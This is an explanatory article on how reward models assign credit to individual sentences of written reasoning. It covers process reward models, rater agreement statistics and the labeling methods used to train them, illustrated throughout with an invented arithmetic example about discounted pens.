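# Sentence-level credit assignment in reward models that score written explanations

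## What does it mean to give credit to one sentence of an explanation?

Sentence-level credit assignment means working out how much each sentence of a written explanation adds to, or takes away from, the quality of the whole. The problem arises in training large language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. A second model, the reward model, scores that text, and developers use the score to train the first model or to pick the best of several answers. The score usually covers the whole text. Anyone who wants to find the sentence that spoiled a solution, or to discourage only that sentence in training, needs a score for each sentence, but "a score for a sentence" can mean at least four things.

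The policy is the language model that writes the explanation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. An explanation is the reasoning the policy writes with or before its answer. Language models process text in tokens, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one.

### How a reward model scores a response

A reward model stands in for a human judge. To build one, developers show people a question with two responses and ask which is better. Each judgement yields a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number.

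The training rule rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The Bradley–Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the choice people actually made:

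loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The model then gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the raters had picked the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and zero does not mark the line between good and bad. This matters when single sentences are given positive or negative values.

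Developers can have the policy write several responses to a question and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). They can also use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the policy becomes more likely to write high-scoring text.

When a question has a checkable answer, developers can train a reward model on correctness instead of preferences. An outcome reward model gives the whole response one score, based on whether the final answer is right. Many versions produce a number at every token, but all the tokens in a response have the same training label, so, as Lambert points out, the training does not capture reasoning errors along the way. A process reward model, or PRM, gives a score after each step of the response. It needs a training label for every step, often "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect".

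### One number, many sentences

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines credit assignment as the problem of determining which actions are responsible for observed rewards. A policy's actions are tokens. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) estimates that a typical piece of reasoning takes about 500 tokens for primary-school arithmetic and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, with a single reward at the end.

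The simplest training rule shows what happens to that verdict. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for language models, the update to the policy is

(R − b) × (sum over all tokens of the direction that makes that token more likely)

where R is the reward for the whole response and b is a baseline, such as the average reward for that question. One factor, R − b, multiplies every token. If the response did badly, training makes its sound sentences less likely along with the faulty one. Sound sentences also turn up in successful responses, so some of this unfairness washes out over many samples, and Zhang calls the uniform treatment a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts.

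An invented example will serve to show what a finer score might be. The question: pens cost $3, orders over $20 get $4 off, what do 8 pens cost? The policy writes:

1. Eight pens cost $24.
2. That is over $20, so the discount applies.
3. Such discounts are common.
4. Taking $4 off $24 leaves $21.
5. So the pens cost $21.

The right answer is $20, so a good outcome reward model gives the response a low score. But the score alone doesn't show which of the five sentences is to blame.

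### Four meanings of a sentence score

*Correctness* is whether a sentence is true or follows from what precedes it. Most people would probably look for this if asked to mark an explanation. Standard PRM labels also record whether each step is correct, which, as Lambert notes, may not match whether the policy is on the right path.

*Progress* is the probability of reaching the right answer after a sentence minus the probability before it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the prefix, which is the question and the explanation up to and including that step. Developers can estimate this probability by having the policy finish the text many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a common labeling rule ignores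 progress. The rule labels a step good if any continuation from it succeeds, so it treats a step that raises the probability from 10% to 50% the same as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%.

*Contribution* is how much a sentence raises or lowers the reward model's score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version, which subtracts the score of the text up to the sentence's start from the score of the text up to its end. Any constant added to all scores cancels out. Other methods of dividing a score among sentences include Shapley values, from game theory. Under any of these methods, contribution describes the reward model, including its mistakes.

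*Influence* is how much a sentence changes the policy's final answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures it by sampling 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it, where the policy may write something else. The two sets of final answers are compared by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Because the policy often writes the same sentence again, the paper's main measure counts only replacements that differ in meaning.

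The pens example can illustrate all four with some assumed numbers. Suppose every continuation ends in either $20 or $21, and the chance of $20 is 0.80 before the first sentence and 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05 after each of the five sentences in turn. Suppose also that the reward model gives higher scores for fluent prose and a firm conclusion and only slightly lowers them for the subtraction error, so that its score is 0 before the first sentence and then 0.5, 1.1, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.9. The influence values below are plain divergences, without the filter for similar replacements.

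| Sentence | Correctness | Progress | Contribution | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eight pens cost $24 | true | +0.10 | +0.5 | 0.04 |
| 2. The discount applies | true | +0.05 | +0.6 | 0.02 |
| 3. Such discounts are common | true | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| 4. $4 off $24 leaves $21 | false | −0.85 | −0.2 | 1.99 |
| 5. So the pens cost $21 | follows from 4, but false | −0.05 | +0.7 | 0.02 |

Sentence 3 is true but useless, so a rater who checks facts gives it a plus, while a measure of progress gives it zero. This reward model gives it a small bonus for sounding sensible. People also disagree about how to treat such sentences. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators of one dataset marked as necessary to an argument and annotators of another marked as unnecessary. There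 is even a case for not penalizing sentences that make no progress. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which argues for scoring steps by progress, observes that language models might need to write trivial or repetitive steps on the way to a right answer.

Sentence 5 is harder to judge. If $4 off $24 did leave $21, the pens would cost $21, so the inference is sound, but the statement is false. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, call a valid step that rests on a wrong premise an accumulation error, and distinguish it from a native error, such as the bad subtraction in sentence 4. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) records only the position of the first error, because the correctness of later steps may become ambiguous, so sentence 5 would get no label of its own. Its progress is close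 to zero because sentence 4 had already introduced the error. Sentence 5 can therefore get a plus for valid inference, a minus for a false statement, almost nothing for progress, or no label at all, and each result is correct for the question being asked.

Sentence 4's influence score of 1.99 has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or hurt, even though the sentence stands out or at least scores low in every column. A sentence that corrected the mistake and restored $20 would also have a large influence. With more than two possible answers, a sentence that changed a wrong $24 to a wrong $21 would have influence but make no progress.

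These differences also appear outside toy problems. Lee and Hockenmaier treat validity and utility, which correspond roughly to correctness and progress, as independent criteria. They cite a test on olympiad-level problems in which 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained invalid reasoning. Researchers use the name PRM for both kinds of scorer, which adds to the confusion. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that the name should be kept for models that judge whether the current step is correct. On this view, a model that predicts future success is a value model, and training a PRM on success counts from sampled continuations implicitly adds a value model's aims. The point seems right, but common usage doesn't follow it, so readers have to check how the developers made the labels to know what a published PRM score measures.

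After choosing one of the four meanings, a researcher must still choose what to compare the sentence with. Zhang defines credit as the expected reward with the actual piece of text minus the expected reward with a replacement, both starting from the same state, and insists that researchers state where the replacement comes from. Sentence 4 gets large negative credit if the replacement is "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $20", but zero credit if the replacement is another incorrect subtraction.

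Deleting a sentence can mislead too. If someone removed sentence 1, the policy would probably work out the $24 a line later. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how reasoning models often reintroduce the content of a removed sentence later, and proposes a stricter measure that requires the content to stay absent from the whole text. The choice of measure can change which sentences rank as most important. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations shifted the answer most when they cut the policy off after each sentence and forced an immediate answer, but that sentences that planned or expressed doubt had the most effect when they let the policy carry on writing. They suggest that earlier sentences may already have determined which calculations would follow.

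### Cutting the text

Giving credit to part of an explanation requires dividing the explanation into pieces. Single tokens may be too small a unit because, as Qiu and colleagues argue, they often have no clear meaning in isolation and even people struggle to grade them. A whole response is too large because it can mix four acceptable sentences with one bad one. Sentences fall between the two. The 20 pieces of reasoning that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

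The obvious way to split an explanation into sentences is to cut at full stops, which mostly works in ordinary prose. It works for the pens only because the prices are whole dollars. At $3.50 a pen, the rule would split the price into "$3" and "50". It would also split code, where a full stop often joins an object to one of its functions. One of the common rules that *PDCR* (2026) lists is to require a space after the full stop. This keeps decimals whole, but it can miss the end of an equation on its own line, which may have no full stop.

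Many developers split explanations into steps at line breaks or blank lines. In Xiong and colleagues' work, the policy tended to put blank lines around its equations, so "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" became one step and the equation it introduced became the next. The first of those steps contains nothing to judge. Code is harder to split because its parts nest inside one another and depend on later lines. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* that scoring every line adds noise and breaks up the syntax, while scoring every function loses much of the detail that PRMs exist to provide.

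Some methods instead divide the explanation by meaning. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) replaces all line breaks with spaces and has a language model divide the text again. Xiong and colleagues wrote rules for dividing the text and trained the policy to mark its own chunks as it writes. Under these rules, a chunk should serve one objective, and a new chunk should start when the work enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. Other methods divide the text where the policy's confidence in the next token changes, though *TRACES* (2026) argues that these methods often split steps between equations and need access to the model's internals. It also finds no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is.

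The scores depend on how the explanation is divided into steps. If sentences 4 and 5 form one step, its progress is −0.90, the sum of their separate values, and the puzzle about sound inference from a false premise disappears because the step as a whole is plainly wrong. The step's contribution is +0.5, so the imagined reward model now credits the step that contains the error. If sentences 2 and 3 are joined, the idle remark becomes part of a useful step and no longer gets its own score.

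Segmentation also affects training. Qiu and colleagues used a neural network to find sentence boundaries, with a fallback that cuts over-long pieces at punctuation marks, and tried three sizes of it. They compared each trained policy with the model it started from on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts for which another model picks the better response. The policy trained with the smallest segmenter won 71% of its comparisons, and the one trained with the middle-sized segmenter won 78%. After a correction for response length, the order reversed, to 66% and 59%, so much of the apparent gain from better segmentation may come from longer answers.

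## How do people mark single sentences, and how far do they agree?

The most direct way to score a sentence is to have a person mark it. Several research groups have collected such marks, but their raters answered different questions, so a sentence that counts as an error in one dataset may be neutral in another and unmarked in a third.

### What raters mark

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human marks on single steps of mathematical solutions, which OpenAI released the same year. A language model wrote the solutions, one step per line, and raters marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The raters could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. After a short first phase, which produced about 5% of the marks, raters stopped marking a solution at its first negative step.

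The paper defines the neutral mark in two ways. In the main text, it stands for ambiguity, as when a step is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix on labeling instructions, a neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves towards the solution, and every other step is negative. The idle third sentence of the pens example, "Such discounts are common", is neutral under the appendix's definition, although it is not misleading. Taken literally, the instructions also make a correct step negative if its arithmetic is hard to check.

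*VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, uses a similar scale of good, OK and bad. Its instructions explicitly classify a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort. The standard for progress is more lenient, since a step that leads in the wrong direction can still be good if the approach was logical.

In Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters highlight the words at fault and name the type of error. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to answers a few sentences long, which a model wrote from Wikipedia passages. Raters highlighted two kinds of error: text that is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that the passages contradict or don't support. Missing information has no location in the text, so raters judged it for the answer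 as a whole.

Raters give each highlighted span one type of error, and if they find a span irrelevant, they don't check whether it is true. The remark about discounts would count as an error here, whether or not discounts are common. This rule is partly why 76% of the highlighted errors fell into the first group and only 24% were factual.

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of the three categories, then used all three to train a policy. They compared it with a policy trained on preferences between whole answers, collected from the same raters. The policy trained on detailed marks made fewer errors of both highlighted kinds. The difference in overall quality was smaller, with raters preferring that policy's answer in 30.5% of cases, preferring the other policy's in 24.5%, and calling the rest a tie. The categories also conflicted. Without the reward model for relevance, the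 policy copied large parts of the passages, which made its answers about three quarters longer.

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) have raters judge facts and logic separately. Their dataset, REVEAL, contains explanations that three language models wrote for questions on general knowledge, sports and numerical estimates. Raters first decide whether a step is relevant to the question, and then whether it introduces a fact, draws an inference or does both. In a separate task, raters compare each factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and mark it as fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or unsupported. They judge whether each inference follows from the earlier steps, assuming that any outside facts in those steps are true.

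One example in the paper states that Texas has 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, so Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference is valid. Rating facts and logic separately lets raters record that a step follows logically but is false, which they couldn't do on a single scale from good to bad. Steps that the sources don't support can also be true. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 unsupported steps by hand, 19 were false and 21 were correct. For most of the correct steps, the retrieved paragraphs were irrelevant or did not settle the matter without further knowledge.

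### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters read the same 100 sentences and each marks 10 as faulty, but only 5 of their choices match. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, so their agreement is 90%. But two people who each picked 10 sentences at random would, on average, agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%.

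Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead and works for any number of raters, even if some labels are missing:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels will differ. The pool here contains 20 "faulty" and 180 "sound" labels, so it is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. The raters disagreed on 10% of the sentences, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

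If the raters had each called 50 sentences faulty and still disagreed on 10, they would again have agreed on 90%, but kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa is low in the original example because when one rater calls a sentence faulty, the other agrees only half the time. Assigning blame to particular sentences requires agreement on the faulty ones, and raters can lack that agreement but still have a high overall rate because they easily agree on the many sound sentences.

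### How far raters agreed

For REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues used a pool of 13 raters, ran three pilot rounds to select and train them, and collected five labels per item. Alpha was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. In the part of the dataset they kept for testing models, 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. If individual raters also called about that share correct, an alpha of 0.46 would mean that two raters agreed on roughly 88% of the logical steps, but that when one rater marked a step incorrect, a second did so only a little more than half the time. These estimates are rough because the 87.5% comes from data that excludes the most disputed answers.

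Wu and colleagues had two raters mark each of 300 answers. The raters rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed much more often on whether a larger piece of text contained an error. They agreed on 92% of sentences for factual errors, and on 83% of sub-sentences (pieces that end at a comma or semicolon) for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. They agreed on 85% of answers about whether information was missing. The researchers chose the units for their reward models based on this agreement.

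Those percentages are not corrected for chance, but the training data allow a rough correction. About 48% of the sub-sentences in the training data contained an error of the first kind, which gives a kappa of about 0.66. About 32% of the sentences contained a factual error, which gives a kappa of about 0.82. The second estimate is probably too high, because the training data leave out sentences that raters marked only as irrelevant. Even so, agreement seems to have been better than in REVEAL, perhaps partly because the researchers counted agreement only on whether a piece of text contained a given kind of error. It may also have helped that the raters had the relevant passages in front of them and could consult an answer written by a person.

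Wu and colleagues report that their raters agreed more on each type of detailed mark than on which of two answers was better, and they attribute this to the marks' more concrete definitions. If that holds elsewhere, marks on sentences are more reliable and more informative than the preference pairs that most reward models depend on.

People can agree almost perfectly when the task is mechanical. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) asked at least three people to find the first error in each explanation of a word-sorting, object-tracking, logical deduction or multi-step arithmetic problem. Alpha ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. The researchers chose these tasks because the mistakes would be unambiguous and no expert knowledge was needed, so these values are closer to an upper limit than to what one can expect from ordinary explanations.

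*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean kappa of 0.82 in law, which looks like a much harder case. Three raters marked misreadings of the law, invented facts and irrelevant premises in answers to questions on US civil procedure. They marked only ten explanations, all by one small model. These probably contain about 55 steps in total, so each additional disagreement would lower kappa by about 0.04. The raters could also check their marks against an expert's answer to each question. The result suggests that student raters with an answer key can apply a list of legal errors consistently, but it is weak evidence that lawyers without a key would agree.

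Agreement can also vary widely within one project. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of a system that searches for documents while it works on a question, and the researchers checked the labels against those of frontier models. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. The label for a reasoning step depended on whether it added "new useful information", which the researchers call inherently subjective. These values describe agreement between models, and reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. Members of the research team also marked 50 of the system's runs and matched the original labels on 84% of steps.

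### Why raters differ

Jacovi and colleagues read every step on which fewer than three of the five raters had chosen the same label. There were 199 such factual steps and 52 logical ones. They looked at the raters' written reasons and assigned each step one or more likely causes of the disagreement.

Ambiguity in the explanations and the instructions was a common cause of disagreement. An unclear reference or standard of comparison affected 31% of the disputed logical steps and 13% of the factual ones. The label definitions caused the difficulty in another 24% of the disputed factual steps. Jacovi and colleagues think better guidance on how the labels differ would settle some of these cases.

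Relevance is harder to define. It was in dispute in 23% of the contested logical steps, and it was also difficult for the reward models that Wu and colleagues trained. The researchers examined 20 sub-sentences on which the relevance model and the human label differed, and every case involved background information that could reasonably be called helpful or irrelevant.

Some raters lack the knowledge to judge a step. Specialized knowledge was a factor in 13% of the disputed factual steps, and general knowledge or inference in 26%. One remedy is to let raters abstain, as in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), where they could say they lacked the expertise to evaluate a step.

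Another remedy is to hire experts, though experts disagree too. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited people who had, or were studying for, a degree in one of seven fields to highlight errors in long answers and choose the better of two answers. Agreement on the better answer, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law, with a mean of 0.36. These values come from about 15% of the data and don't measure agreement on the highlighted errors. They do show that people educated in a field don't necessarily share a standard for judging answers.

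Datasets also differ on whether a later step inherits an earlier error, as when "So the pens cost $21" follows correctly from a bad subtraction. In PRM800K, such a step has no mark because raters stop at the first error. Tyen and colleagues adopted the same rule to avoid the ambiguity. In REVEAL, raters keep going, but the logical correctness of a step after a faulty inference is undefined. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks the steps of laboratory protocols, allows several errors per protocol and says that an early error doesn't automatically make every later step wrong.

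Raters can disagree about steps that follow an error even when they have an explicit rule for marking them. In REVEAL, an invalid inference in an earlier step contributed to 29% of the disputed logical steps, perhaps because raters must agree that the earlier step was invalid before they can apply the rule. Stopping at the first error avoids most of this disagreement and saves work, but it doesn't record a second, independent mistake.

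Finally, people disagree about how much a step may leave out. Suppose the policy had written only "With the discount, eight pens cost $20". The sentence is true, but it skips a multiplication, a check against the $20 threshold and a subtraction. One rater might do the sums and accept it, while another might want to see them written out. The rater must decide what counts as easy to verify under PRM800K's standard, and as extensive effort under *VersaPRM*'s. Mishra and colleagues used a separate label for a right conclusion that the stated premises don't fully justify. Their raters applied it to only one of 120 conclusions, so either such gaps were rare or the raters filled them in without noticing.

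Personal habits may account for some of the rest. In *General Purpose Verification*, eight people judged steps for relevance, arithmetic, consistency and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely on all four, even arithmetic, and the paper suggests that people have different styles of reasoning. The agreement measure may also contribute if it corrects for chance, because a few stray marks can lower such a score sharply when nearly all calculations are right. If two raters each mark 2 of 100 calculations as wrong but have only one in common, they agree on 98%, but kappa is 0.49.

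### The size of the unit

Highlighted spans match poorly because raters can agree that a sentence is wrong but highlight different amounts of it. For "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $21", one rater may highlight the whole sentence and another only "$21". Wu and colleagues therefore treated a sentence as faulty if it overlapped a highlighted factual error. That makes the marks more consistent but less precise, because a long sentence with one wrong number gets the same label as a sentence that is wrong throughout.

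In the data from Sachdeva and colleagues, 35% of the highlighted spans were phrases, 40% were sentences and 25% ran over several sentences, averaged over five types of error. Marking errors sentence by sentence would therefore obscure where many of them begin and end. Factual errors were usually short, with 42% marked as phrases and only 13% covering more than one sentence. Irrelevant material was longer, and 36% of it ran over several sentences. A single sentence is thus a reasonable unit for factual errors but often too small for irrelevant material.

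### Dropped and outvoted marks

Researchers usually want one label per sentence, so they must decide how to handle disagreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside any answer containing a step on which fewer than three of the five raters agreed. This removed 18% of the answers, and they tested models only on the rest. The removed answers averaged 5.1 steps, compared with 3.4 for those they kept. Longer explanations have more steps to dispute, so a test without disputed answers contains too few of the long explanations for which sentence scores would be most useful. It also leaves out many undisputed steps, since at most 251 of the 847 steps in the removed answers were in dispute.

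The remaining items are also clearer than average, so a model's accuracy on them probably overstates how well it would do on everything a policy writes. The same concern applies to any test that uses only items on which people agree, and it may apply to sets such as ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, where human marks are the standard for judging models that look for errors.

A majority vote keeps disputed items in the data but discards the record of how much raters disagreed. Tyen and colleagues took the majority label and lost almost no information, because their raters rarely differed. More is lost when alpha is below 0.5. Suppose three of five raters call a step correct and two call it incorrect. A reward model trained on all five labels with the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions minimizes that loss by giving the step a probability of 0.6 of being correct. If it is trained only on the majority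 label, it minimizes the loss by giving a probability of 1, the same as for a step that all five accepted. The vote can also discard the best-informed judgement, since four raters who don't know the relevant law or physics can outvote the one who does.

Researchers often remove some disagreement before they measure it. When Wu and colleagues trained their reward model, they ignored spans shorter than five words that raters had marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, partly because many came from very careful or strict raters. They had also chosen their 15 raters after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification test. Lightman and colleagues admitted only raters who matched the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and later dismissed those whose work declined too much. Such checks keep out careless work, but they also select people who apply the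 researchers' standard, so agreement among the remaining raters partly reflects how they were selected.

Jacovi and colleagues published the disputed part of REVEAL separately, with all five labels for each judgement and the raters' written reasons. This lets others see how close each vote was and whether raters who chose the same label had the same reasons.

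## How is a reward model trained to score each step?

People can't mark every explanation a policy writes, so developers train process reward models (PRMs) to score the steps instead. Some PRMs learn from human labels, such as those in PRM800K, but many learn from cheaper labels from other language models. The choice of label largely determines whether the score represents correctness, progress or a mixture of the two.

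### A score after each step

A PRM is usually a language model modified to produce a score at a marker that developers insert after each step. The model processes text from left to right, so each score depends only on the text up to that marker. Developers can therefore compare unfinished solutions while the policy is still generating them, but a later correction can't change the score of a mistake such as "Taking $4 off $24 leaves $21."

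Developers get the score from the marker in different ways. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a single number. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the original layer and added two tokens to the vocabulary, one for a positive verdict and one for a negative. The score is the probability of the positive token when those two are the only options. They argue that this design stays closer to what the model has already learned, so training is less likely to damage its basic language ability.

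Training compares each score r, a number between 0 and 1, with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. The usual loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −(sum over all steps of y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r))

Suppose the label for sentence 4 of the pens example is 0. A PRM score of 0.7 then adds −log 0.3 = 1.20 to the loss, while a score of 0.2 adds only 0.22. Labels can also lie between 0 and 1. If the label is 0.25, the loss is smallest when the score is also 0.25. Some developers, including the Qwen team, drop every step after the first incorrect one, so sentence 5 would have no effect on training.

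*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues applied step feedback to competition mathematics with the PRM800K dataset, and found that a process reward model identified correct solutions more reliably than an outcome reward model.

### Where the labels come from

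A PRM trained on human marks learns the raters' standard of correctness, along with whatever they disagreed about. Human marks are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers looked for automatic substitutes.

Monte Carlo labels need no raters, only questions with known answers. Wang and colleagues (2024) used them to build *Math-Shepherd*, a dataset that many later projects copied or reused. A language model, the sampler, continues a solution several times from the end of a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. If K of N continuations succeed, the step can get either of two labels:

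soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, otherwise 0

Suppose a sampler writes eight continuations after each sentence of the pens example, with these invented results:

| Sentence | True? | Continuations reaching $20 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eight pens cost $24 | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2. The discount applies | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Such discounts are common | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
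| 4. $4 off $24 leaves $21 | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5. So the pens cost $21 | no | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After sentence 4, two continuations redid the subtraction and reached the correct answer. The hard label therefore marks sentence 4 as correct even though it is false, and places the first error at sentence 5. The soft label of 0.25 at least indicates an error at sentence 4.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that eight continuations per step add up to 80 for a ten-step solution.

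The other automatic method is to ask a strong language model to judge each step directly. This targets correctness and needs no sampling, but the labels include the judge's mistakes. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that only large models do this well, so in their view the method mostly transfers a large model's skill at finding errors to a smaller one.

### What a Monte Carlo label measures

The difference between two consecutive soft labels estimates progress. In the table, the difference is −0.75 for sentence 4 and 0 for the idle remark in sentence 3. Neither the label nor the difference measures whether a sentence is true.

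The estimate also depends on the sampler. A sampler that always rechecked its arithmetic might reach $20 in all eight continuations from sentence 4, while one that often mishandled discounts might fail even from sentence 2. The same text would then get different labels. Xie and colleagues object to Monte Carlo labels because the correctness of a step shouldn't depend on which sampler continues it.

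To measure how much this matters, they also produced hard labels with seven samplers from Alibaba's Qwen family and compared them with the human marks in PRM800K. The labels matched the marks on only 61% to 67% of steps. Size didn't help. Labels from the largest sampler, with 32 billion parameters, matched on 63% of steps, while labels from one with 1.5 billion parameters and special training in mathematics matched on 67%.

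Ding and colleagues used four samplers to label ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error, and examined where the labels were wrong. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from questions the sampler rarely solved, where it failed even after a correct start. With the stronger Qwen sampler, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from questions it usually solved, because it could repair the mistake for a while. On the questions a sampler usually solved, misplaced labels tended to be late, often by only a step or two.

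More continuations make a soft label more precise, but they can make a hard label less accurate, because a false sentence passes if any continuation succeeds. The first section assumed that the chance of reaching $20 after sentence 4, which is false, was 0.10. At that rate, the sentence passes 57% of the time with eight continuations and 81% of the time with 16.

Requiring more successes before a step counts as correct made results worse when the Qwen team tested thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million samples. A higher threshold would have caught sentence 4, but on hard problems even a true step may lead to only one or two successes, and the threshold would then mark it as wrong.

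### How the labels compare

To compare the sources of labels, the Qwen team trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of data, then gave each PRM two tests. In the best-of-8 test, the PRM picks one of eight responses to each problem. Its score is the percentage of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. ProcessBench tests whether the PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

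| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Math-Shepherd comes last on both tests, but the other three sources rank in opposite orders on the two. The best-of-8 scores span only 1.6 points, compared with almost 28 on ProcessBench, so they are weak evidence of which labels are better. None of the PRMs beat choosing the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The team ranked responses by multiplying their step scores, and combining the scores another way would also change the best-of-8 results.

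Only the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels and the judge's labels cover exactly the same solutions, so that comparison is the cleanest. The PRM trained on the judge's labels had an F1 score 6.4 points higher. But the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, scored 61.2 when asked directly, so the smaller PRM lacks much of the judge's ability. The human marks had a larger advantage, but they cover different solutions, so the labels alone may not explain it.

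The results also depend on problem difficulty. On primary-school problems, the PRM trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8 and the human-label PRM scored 44.3, although the human raters had marked only solutions from an easier competition set. This fits the finding that samplers mislabel steps on questions they can rarely solve.

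The rankings reverse because the tests measure different things. Best-of-8 gives full credit for a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and policies write many such responses, especially to hard problems. A PRM that penalizes the faulty step may reject the response and lose a point. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels is more likely to accept it, because it has learned to score steps by whether they can lead to the right answer.

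ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the wrong step in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 28.2%. Some published PRMs seem to depend heavily on the final answer. Four that the Qwen team examined gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

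The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples, and the PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

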